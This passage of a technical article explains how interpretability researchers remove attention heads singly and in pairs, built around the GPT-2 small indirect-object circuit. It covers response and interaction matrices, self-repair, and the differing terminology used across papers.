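# Measuring interactions between attention heads by removing them singly and in pairs

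## Attention heads, the residual stream and what it means to remove a head

Pairwise head removal is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs. Attention heads are small units inside a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, that move information from one word of a text to another. A researcher disables one head, or two at once, runs the model again on the same text and records what changes. Doing this for every pair gives a matrix, which researchers can use to try to infer which heads depend on which others and which can substitute for each other. How to interpret the results depends on how a head works, what replaces its output, and whether the rest of the model is allowed to respond to the change.

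### What a head computes

A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and a stack of layers then adds to it. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

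*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this design in terms that later work still uses. The residual stream is the running sum of the starting vector and the output of every head and MLP so far. It does no processing itself. Each component takes its input from the stream through a linear map (called reading) and adds its output to the stream (called writing). An earlier contribution stays in the sum unless a later component writes its negative.

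A head multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Leaving out a constant scale factor, its output at position $i$ is then

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j).$$

The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ determine the weight $A_{ij}$, which is how strongly the head attends from $i$ to $j$. In a model like GPT-2, $j$ can never come after $i$. The head uses these weights to average the values, and the output matrix $W_O$ turns the average into the vector that the head adds to the stream.

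Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so removing one does not change the others' outputs. The removal can affect a head in a later layer through its query, key or value. A change in the query or key alters where the later head attends, while a change in the value alters only what it copies. Often the later head is unaffected, because a head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands, and Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can easily use directions that do not overlap.

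Before each layer reads the stream, and once more before the model computes its output, a normalisation step rescales the vector. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a common alternative, skips the subtraction. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write it as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}\,G, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2},$$

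where $d$ is the number of entries and $G$ a learned rescaling of each. After the final normalisation, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these into probabilities for the next token.

The normalisation divisor depends on the whole stream, so removing one head changes the scale at which every other component's contribution reaches the logits, usually by a little. Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their account because one can fold it into the neighbouring weights, up to a varying scale factor. That is a fair simplification for describing an intact model, but removing a head changes that scale factor.

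### What goes in the head's place

Removing, or ablating, a head means overwriting its output and letting the rest of the model run. Researchers have used three main replacements for that output.

Zero removal replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros at every position. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, credits the method to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier Google model, one at a time and found that removing most of them barely affected performance. Zero is an arbitrary value, however, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zeros gave noisy results.

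They used mean removal instead, which replaces the head's output with its average over some set of texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a reference average and the variation around it. Zero removal deletes both parts, while mean removal deletes only the variation. A head may do different things at different points in a sentence, so *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) takes a separate mean for each token position over 20,000 samples. Mean removal is milder than zero removal but not always more useful. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, it often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another, so the main analysis went back to zero removal as a cruder test of whether the model depends on the heads at all.

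Resample removal replaces a head's output with the output the same head produced on a different input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) attributes to Chan and colleagues the argument that zeros and averages both push the model away from any state it could reach, whereas a resampled output is at least one that the head really produces. Resampling is noisy, because each alternative input gives a different result. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each measurement and still saw large variation from one to the next.

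The donor text also determines which components the experiment finds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experiment finds the components that handle the landmark if the donor is "The Louvre is in", and those that register the language if the donor is the original prompt in Italian.

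Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and treat the three methods as uncontrolled amounts of a single intervention. They take two prompts that call for opposite answers and one internal activation, worth $a$ on the first prompt and $a'$ on the second. Any replacement value $v$ then has a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

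A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the opposite prompt's value. Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on a false one. Replacing the true statement's activation with the average of the two, 2, gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2, so the model receives a stronger "false" signal than a false statement would supply. Two studies that both report "removing" a component may therefore have changed it in quite different ways.

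### Direct and total effect

A head can raise the logit of the right answer directly, by writing towards it in the residual stream, or indirectly, by supplying something that later components use. The direct effect includes only the first. McGrath and colleagues compute it by holding the final divisor at its value from the unaltered run. Each logit is then a sum of one term per component (plus a constant, in some models), and the head's term is its direct effect. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe an equivalent way to remove a head, which is to run the model as normal, then subtract the head's output from the final residual stream and add the replacement. This changes the logits without affecting any other component.

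To measure the total effect, the researcher replaces the head's output and recomputes everything after it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes an intermediate setting, in which the researcher zeroes a head but keeps every attention pattern fixed from an earlier, unaltered run. Later heads then attend to the same positions as in that run, although the information they copy from those positions can change.

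Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a small example of how far the two can come apart. A head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Removing it ought to cost 0.5, if nothing downstream depends on it, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The difference,

$$-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3,$$

is what the rest of the model has made up, and Rushing and Nanda call it self-repair. The 0.3 may come from later heads, from later MLPs or from the change in the final divisor. The gap can also run the other way. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, then 0.3 of the loss would be further damage, from later components that needed the head's output and no longer had it.

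When McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from a model with 7 billion parameters on factual-recall prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One might expect the total effect to be larger, since removing a component destroys its own contribution and may also break other things.

### The indirect object task

Most of the experiments on pairs of heads use a circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for one behaviour. This one accounts for indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To do this task, it is enough to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other.

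Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the IOI margin, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 examples the margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This kept the information that a name belonged in that position and removed only the information about which name.

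They worked backwards from the logits and identified 26 heads in seven groups. In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before. |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it. |
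| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use what the previous-token heads wrote to find the place just after the first "John", and so also signal the repetition. |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name-movers away from "John". |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but write against them, lowering the margin. |
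| Backup name-mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Contribute little until the name-movers are gone, then take over part of their work. |

The evidence is better for some groups of heads than for others. Wang and colleagues tested the name-movers directly. Given the representation of a name, these heads' value and output matrices put that name among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they separated the signal for where the first "John" stood from the signal for which name it was, and found that position had more than twice as much effect. The evidence for the roles of the duplicate-token and induction heads comes more from where they attend, and Wang and colleagues list checks they did not have time to make. The boundary of the backup group is imprecise, because its eight members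 are the heads that cleared a 2% threshold they describe as arbitrary.

The list is also incomplete. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin when every head outside it was replaced by its average output. But a search for cases where the circuit and the full model disagree found sets of heads whose removal left their margins up to 3.09 apart, compared with a full margin of 3.56. The study also did not examine the MLPs in detail, although the model fails at the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

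Even so, the paper gave the field its main test case. Few other behaviours of a real language model come with a published list of parts that researchers can check a new method against. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes IOI as one of the most studied tasks in the field, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) calls the circuit a landmark. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still uses the original grouping of the heads.

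### Why one head at a time is not enough

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difficulty with a toy circuit in which component C works if either A or B supplies its input. Overwriting just one of them has no effect, because the other still supplies the input. A researcher who tests components singly would therefore rule out both, although removing them together would stop C from working. If C needed both inputs, removing either one would be enough to stop it, and single tests would detect both components.

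GPT-2 small behaves rather like the toy. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-movers, the IOI margin dropped by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 0.28 from a starting margin of 2.57. Removing the eight backups along with the name-movers lowered the margin by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. Removing heads singly gives little sign of this. Ranking heads by how much the margin falls when each is removed alone identifies the backups with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

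Exposing such substitutes requires removing at least two heads at once, which in GPT-2 small means testing 10,296 pairs instead of 144 single heads. Removing pairs will still miss some substitutes, because a third head may compensate for the two removed. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the IOI answer. They overwrote heads with their outputs on a donor prompt and checked whether the model's answer followed the donor. In GPT-2 small, the smallest such set had three heads. In each of five models with the same architecture, trained by one recipe from different random starting points, exactly one pair was enough.

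## Two matrices: how one head responds to another's removal, and how their joint removal adds up

Entry $(i, j)$ of the response matrix is the change in head $j$'s output when head $i$ is removed. In the joint-removal interaction matrix, the entry for $i$ and $j$ is the damage to the model's output from removing both heads, minus the sum of the damages from removing each alone. A pair can have a large entry in one matrix and zero in the other, although under some simplifying assumptions one can calculate the interaction from the response.

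### The response matrix

Let $h_j$ be the vector that head $j$ adds to the residual stream in an unaltered run, and $h_j^{-i}$ the vector it adds in a run without head $i$. The entry is the difference

$$\Delta_{ij} = h_j^{-i} - h_j.$$

The matrix is directed because removing a head can change only the heads in later layers. If $(i, j)$ is non-zero, then $(j, i)$ must be zero. Each entry includes every effect of removing $i$ on $j$, whether direct or through other components.

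In GPT-2 small, $\Delta_{ij}$ is a list of 768 numbers at every token position. To fill in each matrix entry, the researcher has to reduce these lists to one number, and the choice of reduction affects which pairs stand out.

One option is to measure the size of the change relative to the head's usual output, $\lVert \Delta_{ij} \rVert / \lVert h_j \rVert$. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied this to whole layers instead of heads. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, ran the rest on ten school maths problems, and computed the relative change in what each later layer added to the stream. They kept the largest value across all tokens and prompts, because some later layers may matter only rarely. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) does the same. Taking the maximum catches a dependence that appears on a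 single token, but it also means that one odd token can determine the whole entry.

The measured effect also depends on the choice of token positions. In a variant of the experiment, Csordás, Manning and Potts skipped the layer only up to a chosen token and measured only the tokens after it, and most layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later computation.

Relative size leaves out the direction of the change. Suppose a head normally writes the vector (4, 3), which has length 5, and the first coordinate is the one that raises the logit of the right answer. Here are three ways it might respond to another head's removal:

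| New output | Change | Relative size | Cosine of the change with the usual output | Change along the answer direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) | (4, 3) | 1 | 1 | +4 |
| (0, 0) | (−4, −3) | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| (4, 8) | (0, 5) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The three responses have the same relative size, although the head doubles its output in the first case and stops writing in the second. The cosine distinguishes these two. A value near 1 means that the head does more of what it was already doing, near −1 that it does less, and near 0 that it adds something different. The cosine does not measure how large the change is, so it is of little use without the relative size.

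The last column is the projection on the answer direction. If $w$ is the vector that converts the final residual stream into the score of interest, such as the IOI margin, then $w \cdot h_j$ is head $j$'s direct effect and $w \cdot \Delta_{ij}$ is the change in it. Both are in logits, so they are easy to compare with damage to the output. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, the eight backup name-movers together contributed 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the removal of the three name-movers, so their combined response along the answer direction was 1.11.

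The answer direction suits heads that write the answer, but it suits the S-inhibition heads much less well. These work by steering the name-movers, so a large change in an S-inhibition head may hardly project on the answer. Researchers need another direction for heads in the middle of a circuit. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, used the average difference between a head's activations under two instructions. Instead of removing the source head, they shifted its output along this direction by two standard deviations one way, then two the other way. They then divided the difference in the later head's projection by the four standard deviations between the two shifts.

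The prompts described links between points and included a question about either whether a two-step path existed or whether a direct link did. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the link question, with the listed links unchanged, raised one head's influence on a later head from 0.0107 to 0.0238. An entry in a response matrix therefore describes a pair of heads on a particular task and may not hold for another task.

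We can also measure a head's response by the change in its attention pattern instead of its output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) does this for the IOI circuit. Removing the name-movers makes the negative name-movers attend less to the correct name, while backup heads attend more to it. This measure detects changes in a head's queries and keys, but it misses cases where only the values change, so that the head attends to the same tokens as before but copies different information from them.

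### The joint-removal interaction

Let $d(i)$ be the damage from removing head $i$, meaning the drop in the chosen output score, and $d(i, j)$ the damage from removing both heads in the same run. The interaction is

$$I(i, j) = d(i, j) - d(i) - d(j).$$

The interaction is zero if removing both heads does as much damage as the two single removals added together. A positive entry means that the joint removal does more damage than that sum, and a negative entry means that it does less.

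There is a second way to read the formula. The difference $d(i, j) - d(i)$ is the damage from removing $j$ when $i$ is already gone, so $I(i, j)$ is the amount by which the absence of $i$ changes the damage from removing $j$. The same holds with the heads exchanged. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an example from the IOI circuit. Head 10.7 is a negative name-mover, so removing it helps: its damage is −1.25. After the removal of S-inhibition head 8.6, the damage from removing 10.7 is only −0.62. The interaction is

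$$-0.62 - (-1.25) = 0.63.$$

By symmetry, removing 8.6 must do 0.63 more damage when 10.7 is missing, even though 10.7 comes two layers later and cannot affect 8.6's output. The interaction describes the pair's combined effect on the score and does not show which head depends on the other.

The result also depends on how one measures damage. Logits are a good choice because they are linear in the residual stream, apart from the final normalisation. Many papers instead use KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and, for small changes, grows with the square of the shift in the logits. Suppose that removing either of two heads shifts the logits by the same small vector, and removing both shifts them by twice that vector. The interaction is zero in logits, but the joint damage in KL divergence is four times the damage from one removal, or twice the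 sum of the damages from the two single removals. If the two shifts were equal and opposite, the joint damage would be zero, and there would still be no interaction in the logits.

This affects how to interpret *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For one group of six heads, the paper reports a ratio of joint to summed damage, measured in KL divergence, of 0.17 to 0.24. It concludes that the heads compensate for each other almost entirely. That may be right, but the ratio would also be low if the heads' effects on the logits partly cancelled, even if no head compensated for another.

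A ratio can also make a small interaction look large when the expected damage is small. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, removes attention heads and selected MLP units separately and then together. Its largest ratio of interaction to expected damage is 0.678, for AFM-OpenMed, where the interaction is 0.122 and the expected damage is 0.180. AlphaMed-8B has an interaction much larger in magnitude, −1.806, but a ratio of only −0.237. The paper rightly bases its conclusion on the undivided interaction.

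### How the two are connected

Suppose that head $i$ is in an earlier layer than head $j$, that removal means replacement with zero, and that the researcher freezes the final normalisation. The score is then a sum of direct effects. Write $c_i$ and $c_j$ for the two heads' direct effects in the intact model, $c_j^{-i}$ for the direct effect of $j$ without $i$, and $R$ for everything else. If no third component responds to either removal, $R$ is the same in all four runs:

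$$\begin{aligned}
\text{intact:} &\quad c_i + c_j + R\\
\text{without } i\text{:} &\quad c_j^{-i} + R\\
\text{without } j\text{:} &\quad c_i + R\\
\text{without both:} &\quad R
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting each of the last three lines from the first gives the damages:

$$d(i) = c_i + c_j - c_j^{-i}, \qquad d(j) = c_j, \qquad d(i,j) = c_i + c_j.$$

Putting these into the definition of the interaction, nearly everything cancels:

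$$I(i, j) = c_j^{-i} - c_j = w \cdot \Delta_{ij}.$$

So in this simple case, the interaction equals the increase in $j$'s direct effect when $i$ is removed, which is the response matrix measured along the answer direction.

For example, say that head A contributes 2.0 to the score and head B contributes 0.5, but B contributes 1.4 once A is gone. Leaving out $R$, the four runs are:

| Heads present | A's contribution | B's contribution | Score | Damage |
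|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| A only | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The interaction is $2.5 - 1.1 - 0.5 = 0.9$, and B's contribution rose by the same amount, $1.4 - 0.5 = 0.9$. Self-repair after A's removal, as Rushing and Nanda define it, is also $2.0 - 1.1 = 0.9$, because A's own contribution was 2.0 but the score fell by only 1.1.

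The derivation also works for mean removal and resample removal. The replacements contribute to the score, but these contributions cancel if each head gets the same replacement in the single and joint runs.

### When other components respond

In a real model, other components usually do respond. Each component $k$ other than $i$ and $j$ then adds a term of its own, and the full formula is

$$I(i,j) = \left(c_j^{-i} - c_j\right) + \sum_k \left(c_k^{-i} + c_k^{-j} - c_k^{-ij} - c_k\right).$$

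The extra term is $k$'s contribution without $i$, plus its contribution without $j$, minus its contribution without both, minus its contribution in the intact model.

The term is zero if $k$ responds to neither removal, or if its response to the joint removal is the sum of its responses to the single removals. Suppose component C contributes 0.2 in the intact model, 0.5 without A and 0.4 without B. If it contributes 0.7 with both removed, its term is $0.5 + 0.4 - 0.7 - 0.2 = 0$, and the interaction between A and B is still 0.9. If it contributes 1.0 with both removed, its term is −0.3 and the interaction falls to 0.6.

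The term can be nonzero even when C is linear. Suppose C reads only B and adds a further half of B's contribution. It contributes 0.25 in the intact model, 0.7 without A, and nothing whenever B is removed. Its term is $0.7 + 0 - 0 - 0.25 = 0.45$, which raises the interaction to 1.35. Removing A affects C only through B, so it has no effect on C once B is removed. In cases like this, the interaction includes B's response twice, once directly and once through the component that reads B.

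There is no general reason to expect these terms to be small. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) considers removals spread over several layers and compares the model's real output with the output it would have if every remaining component contributed what it did before the removal. The difference is exactly the sum of one term for each layer containing a removed component and a remainder from interactions between layers. Khemais derives an exact formula for this remainder in the two-layer case but could not bound its size across many layers. In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, three of five IOI examples had a measurable interaction between layers.

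### Pairs in the same layer

Two heads in the same layer cannot respond to each other's removal, so both response entries are zero, and so is the first bracket in the formula. The interaction can still be nonzero, because a later component may read both heads' outputs and combine them non-additively.

Two heads might each write 1 in the same direction, with a later component that outputs their sum, capped at 1. Removing either head alone then leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it by 1, so the interaction is 1. Attention and MLPs can both behave like this over some range of inputs, and the final normalisation can produce an interaction even when nothing else follows the two heads.

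To see where such interactions come from, imagine turning each removal up gradually, with $s$ and $t$ running from 0 (head intact) to 1 (head removed), and let $y(s, t)$ be the score. If the score varies smoothly, then

$$I(i, j) = -\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt.$$

The interaction is zero if the score is the sum of a function of $s$ and a function of $t$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a similar result for the interaction between one component and the rest of the model, and checked it on 129 small transformers whose weights come from compiled programs. These models keep each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and an operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of the models, every interaction was below 0.00001. Components that share a residual stream therefore interact only if some later operation combines their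 contributions non-additively.

Several important pairs of heads in the IOI circuit share a layer. Name-movers 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer as 9.0 and 9.7, which Wang and colleagues listed as backups. The third name-mover, 10.0, comes later. Head 9.0 therefore cannot change its output when any of the name-movers is removed, and it can interact with them only through later parts of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no such interaction. Removing all three name-movers changed the damage from removing 9.0 by at most 0.02.

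### Size and cost

Of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, 792 are within a single layer (66 in each of the 12), where neither head can respond to the other's removal. In each of the other 9,504 pairs, only the later head can respond to the removal of the earlier one, so each pair has at most one non-zero entry in the response matrix. When the heads are ordered by layer, these entries all lie on one side of the diagonal.

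A response matrix takes little computation because a single run without head $i$ gives the responses of all the other heads at once. For GPT-2 small, it takes 145 runs for each batch of text, one with the model intact and one without each of the 144 heads. The joint matrix needs those same runs and another for every pair of heads, including pairs within a layer, for a total of 10,441. Starting each joint run at the layer of the later head avoids about five-eighths of the layer computations in the joint runs, since everything before that layer is the same as in the run without the earlier head.

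The full sweep is manageable for a model of this size. He and colleagues ran their donor-prompt test on every pair of heads in six such models, and on all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in each, which is more runs than a joint matrix needs. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of heads. Qwen3-14B has 1,600 heads, so the response matrix would take 1,601 runs and the joint matrix about 1.28 million.

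Researchers have several ways to spend less:

- **Test fewer heads.** Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, chose ten heads from the IOI circuit. That leaves 45 pairs, and even all 1,024 combinations of present and missing heads are affordable. They also use the same replacement data in all four runs behind an interaction, so that some of the random variation cancels.
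- **Fix one side of the pair.** Gong and colleagues remove the three name-movers as a block and measure how this changes the effect of removing each of the other 141 heads. This takes 284 runs. It gives each head's total interaction with the block, including any that involve more than two heads, but does not divide the total among the three name-movers.
- **Check a whole group first.** MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris suggest removing a set of heads together and comparing the damage with the sum of the single damages. A difference proves that some of the heads interact, without identifying which. If there is no difference, either there are no interactions or they cancel out.

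*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) maps connections from the weights alone, without running the model. It scores how well the directions one head writes to match the directions another reads from. The full map of GPT-2 small, including its MLP neurons, takes 15 seconds to compute on a consumer graphics card. The map contains the connections that the weights allow, but a given text may use few of them.

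### What each matrix leaves out

Only the response matrix shows which head affects which, but a large response may have nothing to do with the task. The head that went from (4, 3) to (4, 8) in the earlier example changed by as much as the size of its usual output, yet the answer's logit stayed the same. Small responses can also make important components look unimportant. Csordás, Manning and Potts found that skipping layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the layers after them relatively little, but altered the model's predictions about as much as skipping earlier layers. They infer that the late layers work largely independently of each other, each refining the prediction.

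Mohapatra and Bassett measured both kinds of effect on the same components, three heads and one later point in the residual stream. They treated the influences between components as one profile and each component's importance for the answer as another, then measured how far each profile rotated when the task changed. The influence profile rotated further than the importance profile in all four models tested, but the difference ranged from less than 1 degree in Falcon-H1-7B to 30 degrees in Gemma-2-9B. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because the point in the residual stream accounts for at least 97.8% of the importance profile's squared length, so changes in the heads' importance could rotate that profile only a little.

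Unlike the response matrix, the joint matrix has every entry in units of the output score, so it measures something that matters for the task. But it is symmetric, so it doesn't show which head responds to the other. A non-zero entry could come from $j$ responding to $i$, from a later component that reads both, or from several such effects partly cancelling. A zero entry could mean that there are no such effects or that they cancel completely.

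The response matrix takes much less compute than the joint-removal matrix, but running joint removals only on the pairs with large responses would miss every interaction within a layer. It would also miss any pair in different layers whose only connection is a later component that takes input from both.

### Names in the literature

Papers do not agree on what to call either quantity. Some use the same word for different things, and others report a ratio where a reader might expect a difference. These differences affect the result in Ye (2026), *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*. Ye trained small transformers to sort numbers and removed components that seemed unimportant. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points, which Ye describes as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict. Ye's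 figure is the joint drop divided by the average drop for one component. Dividing by the sum of the individual drops, as in the definition of $I$, would give about 7 for two components and less for a larger group.

The table compares the terms. It includes *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), which measures responses between whole layers.

| Work | Term | What it measures |
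|---|---|---|
| *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* | Later-layer effects | Response, as relative size |
| *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* | Relative disturbance | Response, as relative size |
| Mohapatra and Bassett | Influence | Response to a nudge, projected on a task direction |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Cross-interaction | $I(i, j)$ |
| Gong and colleagues | Second-order non-additivity | $I(i, j)$ for every logit at once |
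| *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* | Synergy | $I$ between attention heads and MLP units |
| Aghilar and colleagues | Second-order mixed difference | $-I(i, j)$, with damage measured as added loss and all other heads present |
| *Gotta Catch them all* | Additivity | Joint damage compared with the summed damage, in KL divergence |
| Ye | Superadditivity | Joint damage divided by the average single damage |
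| Khemais | Interaction | Real output minus the output expected if surviving components did not respond |

Khemais's use of "interaction" is the easiest to misread, because the value can be non-zero when only one head is removed, if a later MLP responds. "Redundancy" can also mislead, since *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* uses it for negative interactions, while Ye infers it from a positive one.

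## What the sign of an interaction means

If two heads both help with a task, a positive joint-removal interaction usually means that either head can do the job alone, and a negative one usually means that the model needs both. Many papers call the negative case "redundancy", even though that word suggests that either head would be enough.

### OR gates, AND gates and chains

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the basic cases in a one-layer transformer with two heads, A and B. Each head writes the number 1, and a later unit computes its output from their sum, $x$. Removing a head sets its contribution to zero. Changing the later unit gives an OR gate, an AND gate or what they call an ADDER. In the ADDER, B writes 1.5 instead of 1.

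| Gate | Later unit | Intact output | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | $\min(x, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | $\max(x - 1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | $x$ | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The OR gate is the capped sum used earlier to show how two heads in the same layer can interact. In the AND gate, removing either head does all the damage, and removing the other as well causes no more. Adding the two single damages counts the same loss twice, so the interaction is negative.

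A chain gives the same numbers as the AND gate. Suppose that head A finds a piece of information, and head B, in a later layer, uses it to add 1 to the score. A writes nothing towards the answer itself. Without A, B has nothing to work on, and without B, nothing uses what A wrote. The score is 0 in both cases, and still 0 without both heads, so

$$I(A, B) = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1.$$

The direct effects agree, since B's contribution falls from 1 to 0 when A is removed. In the AND gate above, A and B are in the same layer and neither responds to the other's removal. The joint matrix has −1 for both pairs, but the response matrix entry from A to B is non-zero in the chain and zero in the AND gate.

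Adding a third head, C, that reads only B's output gives an interaction of −1 for all three pairs, including A and C, even though C never reads A's output. The joint matrix therefore shows that the three heads are needed together, but not their order or which ones are directly connected.

Real heads rarely depend on each other completely. If B added 1 with A present and 0.4 without it, removing A would cause a drop of 0.6, removing B a drop of 1, and removing both a drop of 1. The interaction would be 1 − (0.6 + 1) = −0.6.

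The gate reading can fail if one of the heads hurts performance. Say A adds 2 to the score, while B reads A and subtracts 1, so the intact score is 1. Removing A costs 1, because B's contribution disappears too. Removing B raises the score to 2, which is a damage of −1. Removing both costs 1, and the interaction is

$$1 - 1 - (-1) = +1.$$

This is the same value as the OR gate's, although B depends on A and could not replace it. The interaction of 0.63 between S-inhibition head 8.6 and negative name-mover 10.7 looks like an example, since removing 8.6 halves the harm that 10.7 does. A positive interaction always means that removing either head does more harm, or helps less, when the other is missing, and a negative interaction means the reverse.

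A threshold in the output measure can also make additive heads look like an OR gate. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that take images and text, and removes heads that favour the model's prior knowledge over what the image shows. Qwen-VL 7B has 21 such heads. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 flips the answer, no single removal does, which the paper counts as redundancy. But single removals lower the margin of the prior answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points. If the margin were 3 and each head contributed 0.2, no single removal would flip the answer, while removing all 21 would lower the margin by 4.2 and flip it. The heads would look redundant when judged by flipped answers, even though they did not interact in the logits.

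### Two meanings of "redundancy"

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* is one of several papers that use "redundancy" to mean that removing two sets of components together does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. In AlphaMed-8B, removing attention heads lowers the margin by 5.557, removing selected MLP units lowers it by 2.071, and removing both lowers it by 5.822. The separate reductions add up to 7.628, so the interaction is 5.822 − 7.628 = −1.806. The paper explains that the two sets of components overlap. It calls a positive interaction "coupling".

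The damage from removing the MLP units is 2.071 in the intact model but only $5.822 - 5.557 = 0.265$ once the heads are gone. This fits better with MLP units that work on the heads' output, or with a later component that needs both. If the MLP units could replace the heads, removing them should do more damage when the heads are absent. The paper notes that this is a single measurement with no estimate of its variance.

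Another example is *Gotta Catch them all*, which attributes low joint damage to compensation between heads. On two types of prompt, removing the ten most influential heads together does 1.27 to 1.48 times the summed damage of removing each alone, and the paper takes this as a sign that the heads depend on each other. The gates suggest the opposite in both cases, with low joint damage pointing to dependence and high joint damage to compensation. However, the paper's use of KL divergence makes either reading uncertain.

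Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collider experiments. They call a negative interaction, where removing two heads together does less damage than the sum of removing each alone, the expected signature of redundancy, because when one head is missing, another partly compensates. But compensation reduces the damage from removing either head alone, which pushes the joint damage above the sum.

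There is a reasonable case for calling a negative interaction redundancy. If each removal destroys some of the same performance, the damage from the two removals overlaps, and the second removal adds little further damage. But this overlap does not show that either head can do the other's job.

The label also makes sense in experiments that add components instead of removing them. Write $v(S)$ for the score when only the heads in $S$ are present. Starting with neither head, the joint gain minus the two single gains is

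$$G = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing).$$

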